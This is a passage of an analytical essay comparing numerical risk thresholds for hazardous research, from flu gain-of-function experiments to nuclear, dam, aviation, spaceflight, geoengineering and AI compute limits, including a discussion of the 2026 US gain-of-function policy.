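Records of past attacks provide little guidance. Gryphon counted 24 crimes involving biological agents between 1990 and 2015, which killed one person, and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. The only terrorist incident that caused deaths was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. The average incident therefore killed about 0.1 people. But death tolls from terrorism have heavy tails. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a power law in which an attack ten times deadlier is only about three times rarer. With one fatal attack a year and a maximum of 8 billion deaths per attack, this power law implies about 89,000 expected deaths a year. Nearly all of those deaths would come from attacks unlike any that have happened, so neither figure is a sensible basis for deciding about one experiment.

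Measuring risk per laboratory-year also works poorly for misuse. The risk of an accident ends when the laboratory destroys its samples, but a published method remains available indefinitely and may become easier to follow as equipment improves. If publication adds a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that someone uses the method to kill 20 million people, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year, or 10,000 over 50 years. Reviewers would have to consider this risk before publication, and preferably before the experiment, because nobody can reliably withdraw a method once other people have read it.

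### Benefits and safer experiments

Supporters of the ferret experiments claim that the work helps governments prepare for natural pandemics. If scientists know which mutations let a bird flu virus spread through the air, they can look for those mutations in wild viruses and start making vaccines early. Lipsitch and Inglesby report that the CDC sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in samples there. Supporters also value the proof that a few mutations are enough to make H5N1 transmissible between ferrets, which nobody could have been sure of without making such a virus.

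Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that any of this has improved preparation. Scientists have never identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic, so nobody knows whether the warnings are accurate. A mutation's effect also depends on the rest of the virus's genes. The 2009 pandemic strain lacked one mutation on the usual list of danger signs, so anyone relying on the list might have underestimated its danger. When Fouchier's own laboratory added the mutation, the virus became no deadlier or more transmissible.

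They make the same argument against Fouchier's claim that his viruses may be harmless to people. If three-quarters of the strains are harmless, the risk is a quarter as high, but three-quarters of the warnings based on the strains would also lead public health teams to respond to the wrong viruses. An applicant who says that ferret results do not apply to humans should therefore have to lower the estimated benefits as well as the risks.

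Suppose a natural flu pandemic occurs every 30 years and kills 23 million people, as in Klotz's higher estimate. Natural pandemics would then cause about 770,000 expected deaths a year, and a facility expected to cause 8,700 deaths a year would have to prevent just over 1% of them to break even. That might be possible, but the assumed death toll is generous to the facility. Lipsitch and Inglesby put respiratory deaths in the 2009 pandemic at somewhat over 100,000 to 200,000. If the average pandemic killed 2 million people, the facility would have to prevent 13% of the deaths.

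The facility must also do better than any other use of the money. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take this requirement from the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics written after the Second World War. They argue that an experiment that endangers human life must have benefits that outweigh its risks and that no safer method could achieve. Selgelid treats the availability of safer methods as a matter of degree, so research becomes harder to justify as the alternatives improve. His version is easier to apply because two experiments rarely offer exactly the same benefit.

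CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) lists some of the alternatives: vaccines that work against many strains of flu, drugs that act on the patient's cells instead of the virus, and faster ways to manufacture vaccines. None depends on guessing which strain will cause the next pandemic. They may not explain how flu viruses become transmissible, but for public health, answering that question matters mainly as a way to save lives.

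Suppose the risky research would prevent 2% of the 770,000 expected deaths a year, and spending the same money on a broad vaccine would prevent 1.5% at negligible risk. The research would save 15,400 lives a year and cause 8,700 expected deaths, so it looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing. But it would save only 3,850 more lives a year than the vaccine, which is fewer than the deaths it would be expected to cause, so the vaccine is the better choice.

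## Numerical limits in nuclear power, dams, aviation and spaceflight

Reactors, dams, airliners and rockets also expose the public to a small risk of death, and their regulators have mostly set numerical limits on that risk. For a British nuclear site or an American federal dam, the limit works out at about a thousandth of an expected death a year. The 10,000-death threshold is ten million times higher. Some of that gap arises because the figures count different things, but much of it is real.

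### What each limit counts

The table gives the main limits. The last column converts them to expected deaths where that doesn't require guessing how many people are in danger.

| Activity | Risk | To whom | Limit | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear site | Death in a radiation accident | Each person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year, with a lower level of 1 in a million | Depends on the number of people |
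| UK nuclear site | Accidents that kill 100 or more | Everyone | 1 in 100,000 a year, with a lower level of 1 in 10 million | 0.001 a year and 0.00001 a year, for exactly 100 deaths |
| US nuclear plant | Prompt death, or fatal cancer | An average person living nearby | About 1 in 2 million a year, or 1 in 500,000 | Depends on the number of people |
| US federal dam | Expected deaths | Everyone downstream | 0.001 a year | 0.001 a year |
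| Airliner | One kind of failure that prevents a safe landing | Everyone aboard | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 0.0000002 an hour, with 200 aboard |
| US space launch | Expected deaths and serious injuries | The public | 0.0001 per launch | At most 0.0001 per launch |
| Samples from Mars | Escape of an unsterilised particle | Nobody in particular | 1 in a million per mission | Unknown |

The British figures come from *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses the country's nuclear sites. Koessler and colleagues quote the same two figures for individuals, taken from ONR's 2020 guidance. Consultation on the draft closed on 18 September, and the final version is due in December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

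In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, or to their existing risk of dying from cancer. The absolute numbers in the table come from applying these percentages to American death rates in the 1980s. The limits are goals for the commission's rules as a whole, and a plant doesn't lose its licence for missing them.

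The Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many of the large dams in the western United States, is unusual in using expected deaths directly. Its engineers have a stronger case for making a dam safer as expected deaths rise above 0.001 a year, and a weaker one as they fall below it. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* gives the same figure for the Canadian Dam Association. It also lists 1 in 10,000 "lives per year" for large British industrial plants, but this appears to be the British limit on the risk to one member of the public, which is a different quantity. If 10,000 neighbours each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed by a plant each year, it would kill an average of one person a year, rather than 0.0001.

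For airliners, the limit applies to each kind of failure separately. Regulators set a target of one crash in 10 million flight-hours from all technical failures combined, assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the target equally among them. For launches, the Federal Aviation Administration counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and has a second limit of 1 in a million per launch on the risk to any one member of the public. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* likewise tells the British regulator to consider both individual and societal risk.

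If a single escaped particle were certain to kill everyone, the limit for Mars samples would allow 8,000 expected deaths, close to the 10,000-death line. Planners could accept the limit only because they thought an escape would almost certainly do no harm. It sounds like the most cautious limit because it covers the escape of a single particle, and nobody knows whether Martian life exists.

### Where the numbers came from

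The reasoning behind the British figures goes back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the licensing authority for nuclear sites, should publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to form an opinion. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

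HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. A regulator must therefore refuse a risk that is too large, while a risk that is small enough needs no further precaution. For risks in between, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", considering the benefits of the activity and the cost of further reductions.

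HSE based the boundaries on risks people already faced, rather than on a formula like the break-even rule for reviews. According to Risktec, a risk consultancy, HSE set the upper limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year because high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced about that much risk. Risktec considers the limit lenient for oil and gas platforms, where the typical risk is lower. People mostly ignore risks near the lower boundary. HSE estimated that a British person's yearly chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home was about 1 in a million, and from lightning about 1 in 10 million.

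This is a reasonable way to choose a limit for a familiar danger, but it's less helpful for a new one, because people have not yet formed habits that can be observed. HSE also warns that the same chance of death from two different hazards may not mean the same thing to everyone, and that people want risks imposed by others to be much lower than the ones they choose. HSE leaves the final judgement to the people who bear the risk, through public discussion and their representatives, with experts advising. Kent wanted something similar for collider experiments.

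ONR still uses two boundaries. Risk above the upper one, the "basic safety level", is unacceptable, but an old plant may keep running if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk later. Below the lower boundary, inspectors should stop asking for improvements. ONR (2026) proposes to rename this boundary the "regulatory focus level", to make clear that it guides inspectors and is not a target for operators. The draft would also raise several of the lower levels for radiation doses. For people outside a site, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR lists no change to the levels for deaths, though it intends to update the framework after a government panel on tolerable nuclear risk reports.

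### F–N curves

ONR's limit on accidents that kill 100 or more is a single point. Many regulators want a limit for every size of accident, and Koessler and colleagues observe that risk thresholds with several pairs of likelihood and severity seem to be much more common than those with a single pair, such as an expected value. An F–N curve provides such a limit. N is a number of deaths, and F is how often per year an accident kills N or more people. The axes are logarithmic, so a limit of the form

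F = C ÷ Nᵃ

is a straight line with a slope of −a.

With a slope of −1, an accident ten times larger has to be ten times rarer. The line with this slope that passes through ONR's upper limit of 1 in 100,000 for 100 deaths is F = 0.001 ÷ N. Dutch policy for hazardous industrial plants uses a slope of −2, so an accident ten times larger has to be a hundred times rarer. Its line is F = 0.001 ÷ N² for accidents that kill ten or more.

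A hypothetical chemical plant has three possible accidents. One kills 10 people and happens once in 20,000 years on average, another kills 100 and happens once in 200,000 years, and the third kills 1,000 and happens once in 2 million years. F for 10 deaths is the sum of all three frequencies, because each accident kills at least 10 people. F for 100 deaths is the sum of the last two.

| N | Plant's frequency of N or more deaths | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
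|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 18,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 180,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 million years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The plant meets the first limit for accidents of every size but exceeds the Dutch limit for all of them, by a factor of about 6 at 10 deaths and 500 at 1,000. Each accident adds the same amount to the plant's expected deaths, 0.0005 a year, yet the largest exceeds the Dutch limit by the most. This reflects the strong catastrophe aversion built into the Dutch limit.

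A limit on the whole curve also limits expected deaths. An accident that kills n people counts once in F(1), once in F(2), and so on up to F(n), so expected deaths per year are the sum of F over every value of N. For a plant that sits exactly on the line with slope −1, up to a largest possible accident of M deaths, the sum is about

0.001 × (ln M + 0.58)

This is 0.0075 deaths a year if M is 1,000, and only 0.023 if M is 8 billion. For a slope of −2 extended down to one death, the sum never exceeds 0.0017, however large M is. Both are far below 10,000.

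### Extending the lines to everyone alive

Mathematically, these formulas can also be applied to N = 8 billion. The first line then allows human extinction at about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ a year, and the Dutch line at 1.6 × 10⁻²³. The 10,000-death line requires a review only above 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, so it is 10 million times laxer than the first and about 80 quadrillion times laxer than the second.

These results deserve little weight. Regulators drew the lines for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. HSE's example of the worst post-war accident in Western Europe is the 1963 overtopping of a dam in northern Italy, which killed more than 2,000. Extending the line from there to the whole human population multiplies the number of deaths by 4 million, so the slope determines nearly all of the result. Measured from a single death, each extra 0.1 of slope makes the limit on extinction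 about ten times stricter, and changing the slope from −1 to −2 makes it about ten orders of magnitude stricter. A Dutch official who preferred −2 was deciding how much worse it is for an accident to kill a village than a family, and probably had no opinion about the effect on the limit for extinction.

The limit also depends on which point the line passes through. HSE's general guidance for industry treats an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its chance of happening is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. A line with slope −1 through that point allows accidents ten times as often as the line through ONR's point, at every N.

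No one could demonstrate a probability of 10⁻²³ for an experiment except by arguing that the disaster is physically impossible. The 2014 edition of ONR's principles gives 1 in 10 million a year as a typical cut-off, below which engineers at a high-hazard plant need not apply their standard design analysis to a sequence of faults. Far below that level, the chance that the analysis is wrong would outweigh the probability it calculates, as Ord and colleagues argued about colliders. Extending an F–N curve to extinction gives a very precise limit for a case that the people who drew the curve never considered.

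### Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Kent reached a similarly small number by another route, from British rules on radioactive waste. His derivation goes like this:

1. The National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm to health from a disposal site for solid nuclear waste to stay below 10⁻⁵ a year. Operators had to go on looking for improvements until it was below 10⁻⁶. A separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year covered unlikely natural events.
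2. The figures apply to the people most at risk, usually between a few and a few hundred. Kent supposes that a typical accident would kill about five of them.
3. A 10⁻⁶ yearly chance of killing five people is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.
4. A disaster that kills 6 billion people gives the same expected deaths at a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 6 × 10⁹, or about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent thinks people should be averse to risk, so he concludes that an acceptable risk of global catastrophe must be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations also count, he lowers the figure to 10⁻²². Running a collider for ten years at the first limit would carry a total risk of 10⁻¹⁴. The supernova argument for the Brookhaven collider gave a bound on the risk 2 million times higher than this total, and even the strictest bound based on the Moon was 2,000 times higher.

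Kent's limit depends on the starting risk level and the assumed number of deaths in an accident. Kent starts from the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements. Starting from the board's upper limit of 10⁻⁵ instead would give 10⁻¹⁴. Assuming 300 deaths instead of five would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and making both changes would give 5 × 10⁻¹³. With both changes, the limit would be 500 times looser but still more than a million times stricter than the 10,000-death line.

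A more serious difficulty is that the board was limiting the risk to individuals. An experiment with a 10⁻⁶ yearly chance of killing everyone would expose each person to a risk of 10⁻⁶, just as the waste site does. To reach 10⁻¹⁵, Kent needs his separate argument that killing 6 billion people is at least a billion times as bad as killing five. That argument is strong, but it isn't part of radiation policy. Regulators don't always scale their limits in this way either. ONR's upper limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for one person's death and 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 100, whereas Kent's method would give 1 in a million for that accident.

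Kent expected people to call his limit impossibly Utopian, because applying it everywhere might stop many activities besides collider experiments. He replied that nobody had yet identified those activities, and that the policy could change if someone did. He also thought that physicists could have lowered the bounds for Brookhaven considerably with more theoretical work and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments. He considered a further objection, that people enjoy risky pleasures and don't try to maximise their life expectancy. He granted that this was arguable, but answered that most people value saving lives, and that he knew of no other basis for policy on extinction with as much support.

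### How much of the gap is real

Most of the gap for aviation comes from the choice of unit. The aviation limit is one in a billion per flight-hour, and airliners fly a great many hours. Suppose they fly 100 million hours a year, carry 200 people each, and have 100 kinds of catastrophic failure that each occur exactly at the limit. They would then crash ten times a year and kill 2,000 people. The threshold of 10,000 expected deaths is only five times this total, which covers a whole industry that carries billions of passengers.

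ONR has rules against making a risk look smaller by dividing it up or averaging it. Its 2014 principles say designers should not subdivide similar faults to escape the requirements for safety equipment, and the 2026 draft says operators should not justify a short period of high risk only by averaging it over a longer one. A funder with a threshold for expected deaths would need similar rules against splitting projects to stay below it.

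The 10,000-death line looks much less lax when expressed as individual risk. If 10,000 expected deaths in a year fall evenly on 8 billion people, each person has a 1.25-in-a-million chance of dying. This is close to the level at which British inspectors stop asking for improvements to reduce individual risk. By HSE's figures, a British man of 40 had about a 1-in-600 chance of dying within a year from all causes. The extra risk would increase that chance by less than 0.1%, so someone who cared only about their own safety could reasonably ignore it.

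The gap reappears in limits on accidents that kill many people. Klotz's higher estimate for a flu laboratory, just under the 10,000-death threshold, implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,700 of a pandemic that kills 23 million people. ONR considers a nuclear site's risk unacceptable if the site has more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people. The laboratory's pandemic is about 37 times as likely as ONR's limit allows, and would kill 230,000 times as many people. If Klotz is right, a regulator applying ONR's limit would refuse to let the laboratory open, but the 10,000-death rule would not require a risk review.

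The line is a review trigger, while ONR's upper figures are acceptance limits. A trigger ought to be lower than the limit, so this difference makes the comparison worse for the line. Nuclear operators also can't skip review by estimating a low risk. British law forbids anyone to install or run a nuclear reactor without a licence, however safe they say it is, and the licensee must produce a written safety case and review it periodically. Inspectors check that the risk estimate is credible even when it falls below the regulatory focus level. The Brookhaven collider had no such regime. Johnson wrote in 2016 that the laboratory had upgraded the machine and extended its programme without any new safety assessment.

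A better defence is that the industrial limits apply to best estimates from models that engineers can partly check against experience. For research, often the only number available is a risk bound or a guess with a very wide range. The Brookhaven committee's figures ran from about 10⁻²⁵ expected deaths, which meets every limit in the table, to a bound of 60,000, which exceeds them all. With a threshold of 0.001, nearly every such bound would trigger a review. That would be tolerable if the reviews were quick, but it explains why a funder might want a higher threshold for bounds than for estimates. ONR's draft suggests another approach to such cases. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, inspectors may focus mainly on the hazard (how bad the accident could be) instead of relying on a doubtful probability.

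Most of the ten-million-fold gap remains when one laboratory is compared with one nuclear site. Counting a ten-year project instead of a single year reduces the gap by a factor of ten. The larger benefits of some research may justify another factor of ten or a hundred, but reviewers can consider those benefits only if the project is sent to them.

### A trigger for economic analysis

American regulators have a true review trigger for their own rules. Since the 1980s, presidents have required federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of any planned regulation that would affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump restored the old one in 2025. The agency must also compare alternatives and send its analysis to the White House budget office, but crossing the threshold doesn't block the regulation.

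The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at roughly $14 million, so $100 million is equivalent to about seven lives. A threshold of 10,000 expected deaths is equivalent to $140 billion, 1,400 times as much. If the government applied that threshold to its regulations, an agency could impose costs of $100 billion a year without working out whether they were worthwhile.

Seven deaths is also close to the break-even point of about one expected death for a $1 million research review that causes no delay. The closeness is partly luck, because nobody chose $100 million by counting lives. But economic analyses take months of skilled work, much as a serious risk review would, and governments have evidently been willing to pay for them when the value at stake was equal to that of a few lives.

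One weakness of the comparison is that expected deaths from a very unlikely catastrophe are harder to estimate than the cost of a regulation. An agency can usually predict that cost to within a factor of a few, so it can tell whether it will be around $100 million. An estimate of seven expected deaths from a one-in-a-billion catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A trigger of seven expected deaths would send many harmless projects to review, so it would need a quick first screen.

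Johnson describes an even lower trigger for private companies, a one-in-a-million risk of one death. If that is the total risk, it equals a millionth of an expected death. In practice, though, it usually means the risk to each exposed person, so a product at that level with a million users would cause one expected death.

### Predicted and observed accidents

Operators mostly use calculations to show that they meet these limits. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, part of the safety report for a new British reactor design, compares the reactor's calculated risks with the regulator's numerical targets. The calculation helps designers find weak points, but nobody can check the total risk directly. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 accident-free site-years, or 10,000 years at 30 sites, to show that the chance of an accident killing 100 people at a site is below 1 in 100,000 a year.

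Reactor cores have been damaged often enough to compare the record with a numerical limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rate there should have been about two such accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true rate were exactly at the benchmark, three or more would happen about a third of the time, so the record is compatible with it. Counting damaged reactors instead of accidents gives five, because the same tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima, and including partial melts at small early reactors would raise the count further. However, Chernobyl's Soviet designers were not working to an American benchmark, and newer reactors may well be safer.

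A thousand space launches without a casualty would not show that launches meet the American limit, because they would give an upper bound of 0.003 casualties per launch, 30 times that limit. The risk to crews is easier to measure because it is much higher. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that before the accident NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA later lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and the final record was two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 1,500, an error large enough to turn an estimate of 7 expected deaths into about 10,000.

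Aviation has the best record of the industries in the table, but two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly. The model had been in service for less than two years at the time of the second crash. If the fleet had flown 2 million hours by then, a kind of failure that met the one-in-a-billion limit would have been expected to cause 0.002 crashes.

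The limit never applied to this failure because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing therefore placed the failure in a less severe category, for which regulators accept a much higher probability. An applicant for research funding could similarly escape review by estimating the probability of an accident correctly but assuming that somebody would contain it before many people died.

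## How research is selected for review in practice

Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft set a numerical risk threshold, and operators calculate whether they meet it. The US government uses no such threshold to decide which pathogen research to review, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability or a death toll. Under its policy of July 2026, biologists judge whether an experiment could give a microbe one of seven dangerous properties, and whether the result could seriously harm society.

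### The American policy of July 2026

The US Government policy lists these outcomes for a microbe or toxin, which it calls a biological agent:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. weakening people's immunity to it, or the vaccines against it
3. making it resistant to drugs or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
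6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that has died out

Research counts as "dangerous gain-of-function" if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund such research. If a project only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, with similar consequences, agencies may fund it after an outside review. The policy combines an acceptance limit with a review trigger, and states both in words rather than numbers.

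The consequences don't have to include deaths. They could be, for example, a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system working properly, or a loss of trade in a farm product. An altered cattle virus that ruined meat exports but infected no people could qualify, even though its expected deaths would be zero.

Before applying for money, the investigator must attest in writing whether the project falls into either category, and a university official certifies the application. If the project may qualify, the investigator works on an initial risk-benefit analysis with a university committee of at least five experts, none with a conflict of interest. If the agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and committee add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. An independent body serving the whole government then makes a recommendation, within 90 days "to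 the extent practicable". This body may also audit up to 25% of the attestations in which investigators said their work fell into neither category.

The 90-day period starts when the body receives the documents, so it doesn't include the time the university spends on its own analysis. Officials can request a 30-day review for emergencies and national security, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, which is much of what a review would normally establish.

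Reviewers under this policy have less freedom than they would under the 10,000-death line, because they cannot approve a very dangerous project on the grounds that its benefits are even larger. They must make sure that the project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research, and the plan for reducing the risk must change the experiments to keep them out of that category. According to a footnote, assessors should weigh the benefits of new medical treatments against the harm, but the footnote doesn't explain whether a large benefit can take a project out of the banned category.

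The policy also applies after the work begins. An investigator whose project turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Some of the most worrying results have been surprises. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. An estimate of expected deaths made before the experiment would not have accounted for this result.

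### Outcomes instead of lists

Earlier American policies relied on lists of pathogens. The 2012 and 2014 policies covered 15 agents and toxins, and only seven types of experiment with them. The 2024 policy had a much longer list. According to NIH, it included all the pathogens and toxins that the government already controlled most tightly as "select agents", every agent in the highest of four risk groups, and most of those in the second highest. The policy had a separate category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

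Many people in the debate over gain-of-function research seemed fairly satisfied with the 2024 version. Inglesby called it "a very big step forward" in a report that the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2024) republished. Lipsitch gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, though he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky work.

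A list is easy to apply, since two people who disagree about how dangerous a virus is can still agree about whether it's on the list. But it covers only the pathogens someone thought to include. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature, using DNA they had ordered by post. Horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents, although smallpox was.

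The 2026 policy drops the list. Wain-Hobson welcomes this in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) because lists can't cover everything that biologists might do. He also notes that most of the seven outcomes go back to the Fink Report of 2004, so the types of experiment are less new than the range of organisms. Institutions now have to check all their life sciences research, including projects that nobody suspected of being dangerous, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

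Whether some common experiments need review therefore depends on the phrase about societal consequences. For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to mice so they can test a drug in them, and this changes the species the virus infects. Under the old rules, most such work was exempt because the virus wasn't listed. Now it is exempt only if the result couldn't do serious harm to society, and reasonable virologists might disagree about that.

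The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) finds the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. This is a serious problem because an agency can review potentially dangerous research but must refuse to fund dangerous research. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the "error bars" on how officials might apply the policy ran from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

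Others question the need for a new layer of review. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The horsepox case is a partial answer to her first question. In the same article, Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, defends the policy as an attempt to reduce risks while continuing to support science.

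ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published method.

### Guidance that has not yet appeared

How strict the policy is will depend on what agencies tell investigators, and they have said little so far. President Trump ordered the new policy in May 2025 and wanted it within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months. Meanwhile, NIH stopped considering new grants for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the order, and in June it announced that it would suspend existing ones (Reason, 2025). Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of such research, praised the order as a "major step".

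The suspension continues and, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), will end once agencies have published their guidance and set up the review body. Counting from the policy's date, the review body is due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, although another part of the policy gives agencies until mid-January. Universities also have until mid-January to set up their committees. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed only general notices about the policy and said that more details would follow.

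If the pause ends on 17 November, it will have lasted about 17 months. Delaying a project that would save 4,000 lives a year by that long would lose about 5,700 lives. At the one-in-ten chance of averting harm used earlier, the delay would save at least as many lives as it lost only if the project's expected deaths were 57,000 or more. Few of the suspended projects are likely to be that valuable or that dangerous, but a government that wants a low threshold for review should have reviewers ready before it stops the research.

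### One project under both rules

Suppose a federally funded laboratory wants to grow a bat coronavirus in human cells for many generations to see how it changes. The virus might become able to spread between people. The table compares two sets of assumptions about this project.

| | Likely change, moderate pandemic | Unlikely change, extreme pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the virus becomes able to spread between people | 20% | 0.1% |
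| Chance that it then escapes and starts a pandemic | 0.5% | 1% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 5 million | 2 billion |
| Expected deaths | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Result under the 10,000-death line | No review | Review |
| Result under the 2026 policy | Review or ban | Probably no review |

The project has a 20% chance of producing a dangerous change, so it clearly needs attention under the policy. Officials would ban it if they considered 20% a substantial risk, or if the laboratory admitted trying to produce the change. This gives an investigator a reason to describe the aim as observing what happens.

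A project with a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous change may not be reviewed. The policy's definition of having "the potential" for an outcome excludes results that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely. The definition of potentially dangerous research uses slightly different words, so the guidance will have to settle whether this exclusion applies. An expected-harm rule would count the unlikely change because it could cause 2 billion deaths.

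One large advantage of the policy is that its seven outcomes concern what happens to the virus, so an investigator can't easily avoid review by claiming that the laboratory is unusually safe. Under the 10,000-death threshold, a laboratory that claimed ten times better containment would lower its estimate from 20,000 expected deaths to 2,000 and avoid review. Fouchier's adjustments for his own laboratory were far larger than tenfold. Reviewers should consider good containment, but letting them judge it is safer than letting applicants use it to avoid review.

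### Size limits for geoengineering experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. Scientists have proposed numerical triggers for field experiments on it, and these triggers don't require anyone to estimate deaths.

The law professor Edward Parson and the physicist David Keith made the best-known proposal in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013). They measured an experiment by its radiative forcing, the change it causes in the Earth's energy balance. They suggested a moratorium on experiments above about 0.01 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet and the year. Research below about a millionth of a watt per square metre could go ahead under ordinary rules, and experiments between these levels would need further oversight.

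The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and reduced the energy reaching the Earth by about 3 watts per square metre at its peak. If the reduction is proportional to the tonnage, the moratorium would start at about 50,000 tonnes and the ordinary rules would apply below about 5 tonnes. A funder can check the tonnage before the experiment, and it doesn't depend on how optimistic the researchers are.

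An earlier proposal by Granger Morgan and Katharine Ricke also limited an experiment's duration and its effect on the ozone layer. These limits are sensible because two experiments that cause the same amount of cooling could do different amounts of damage. A chemical that reflected little sunlight but destroyed a lot of ozone would look safe if judged by radiative forcing alone.

Size works as a proxy for harm here because aerosol particles don't reproduce, so five tonnes of sulphur dioxide do roughly a ten-thousandth of the damage of 50,000 tonnes. A size limit would be useless for viruses, since one infected worker might be enough to start a pandemic, or for strangelets, since the feared disaster would start with a single strangelet.

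Even for geoengineering, many people's objections have little to do with the size of the experiment. In 2021 a Harvard group planned to test a balloon in northern Sweden. The flight would have released no particles, so no limit on radiative forcing would have sent it to review. The group called it off after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. They worried about where the research might lead and about not having been consulted.

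### Compute, capability and risk thresholds for AI

Lawmakers also set size thresholds for AI models, measured by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, but a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does pose them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶.

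A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because officials thought a fairly small model might be dangerous if it specialised in biology. Lowering the threshold in this way is a crude means of allowing for the severity of harm without estimating it.

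Compute thresholds also go out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. A regulator can lower the threshold, but it will then also cover many harmless models that use the same amount of computation less effectively.

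A capability threshold describes what a model can do. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, one threshold for biology is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Capability is a more direct measure of danger than the amount of computation, but a developer can test it only after some version of the model exists. The result also depends on the test used, since AI matched virologists on laboratory problems in 2025 but gave novices no measurable help in the randomised trial.

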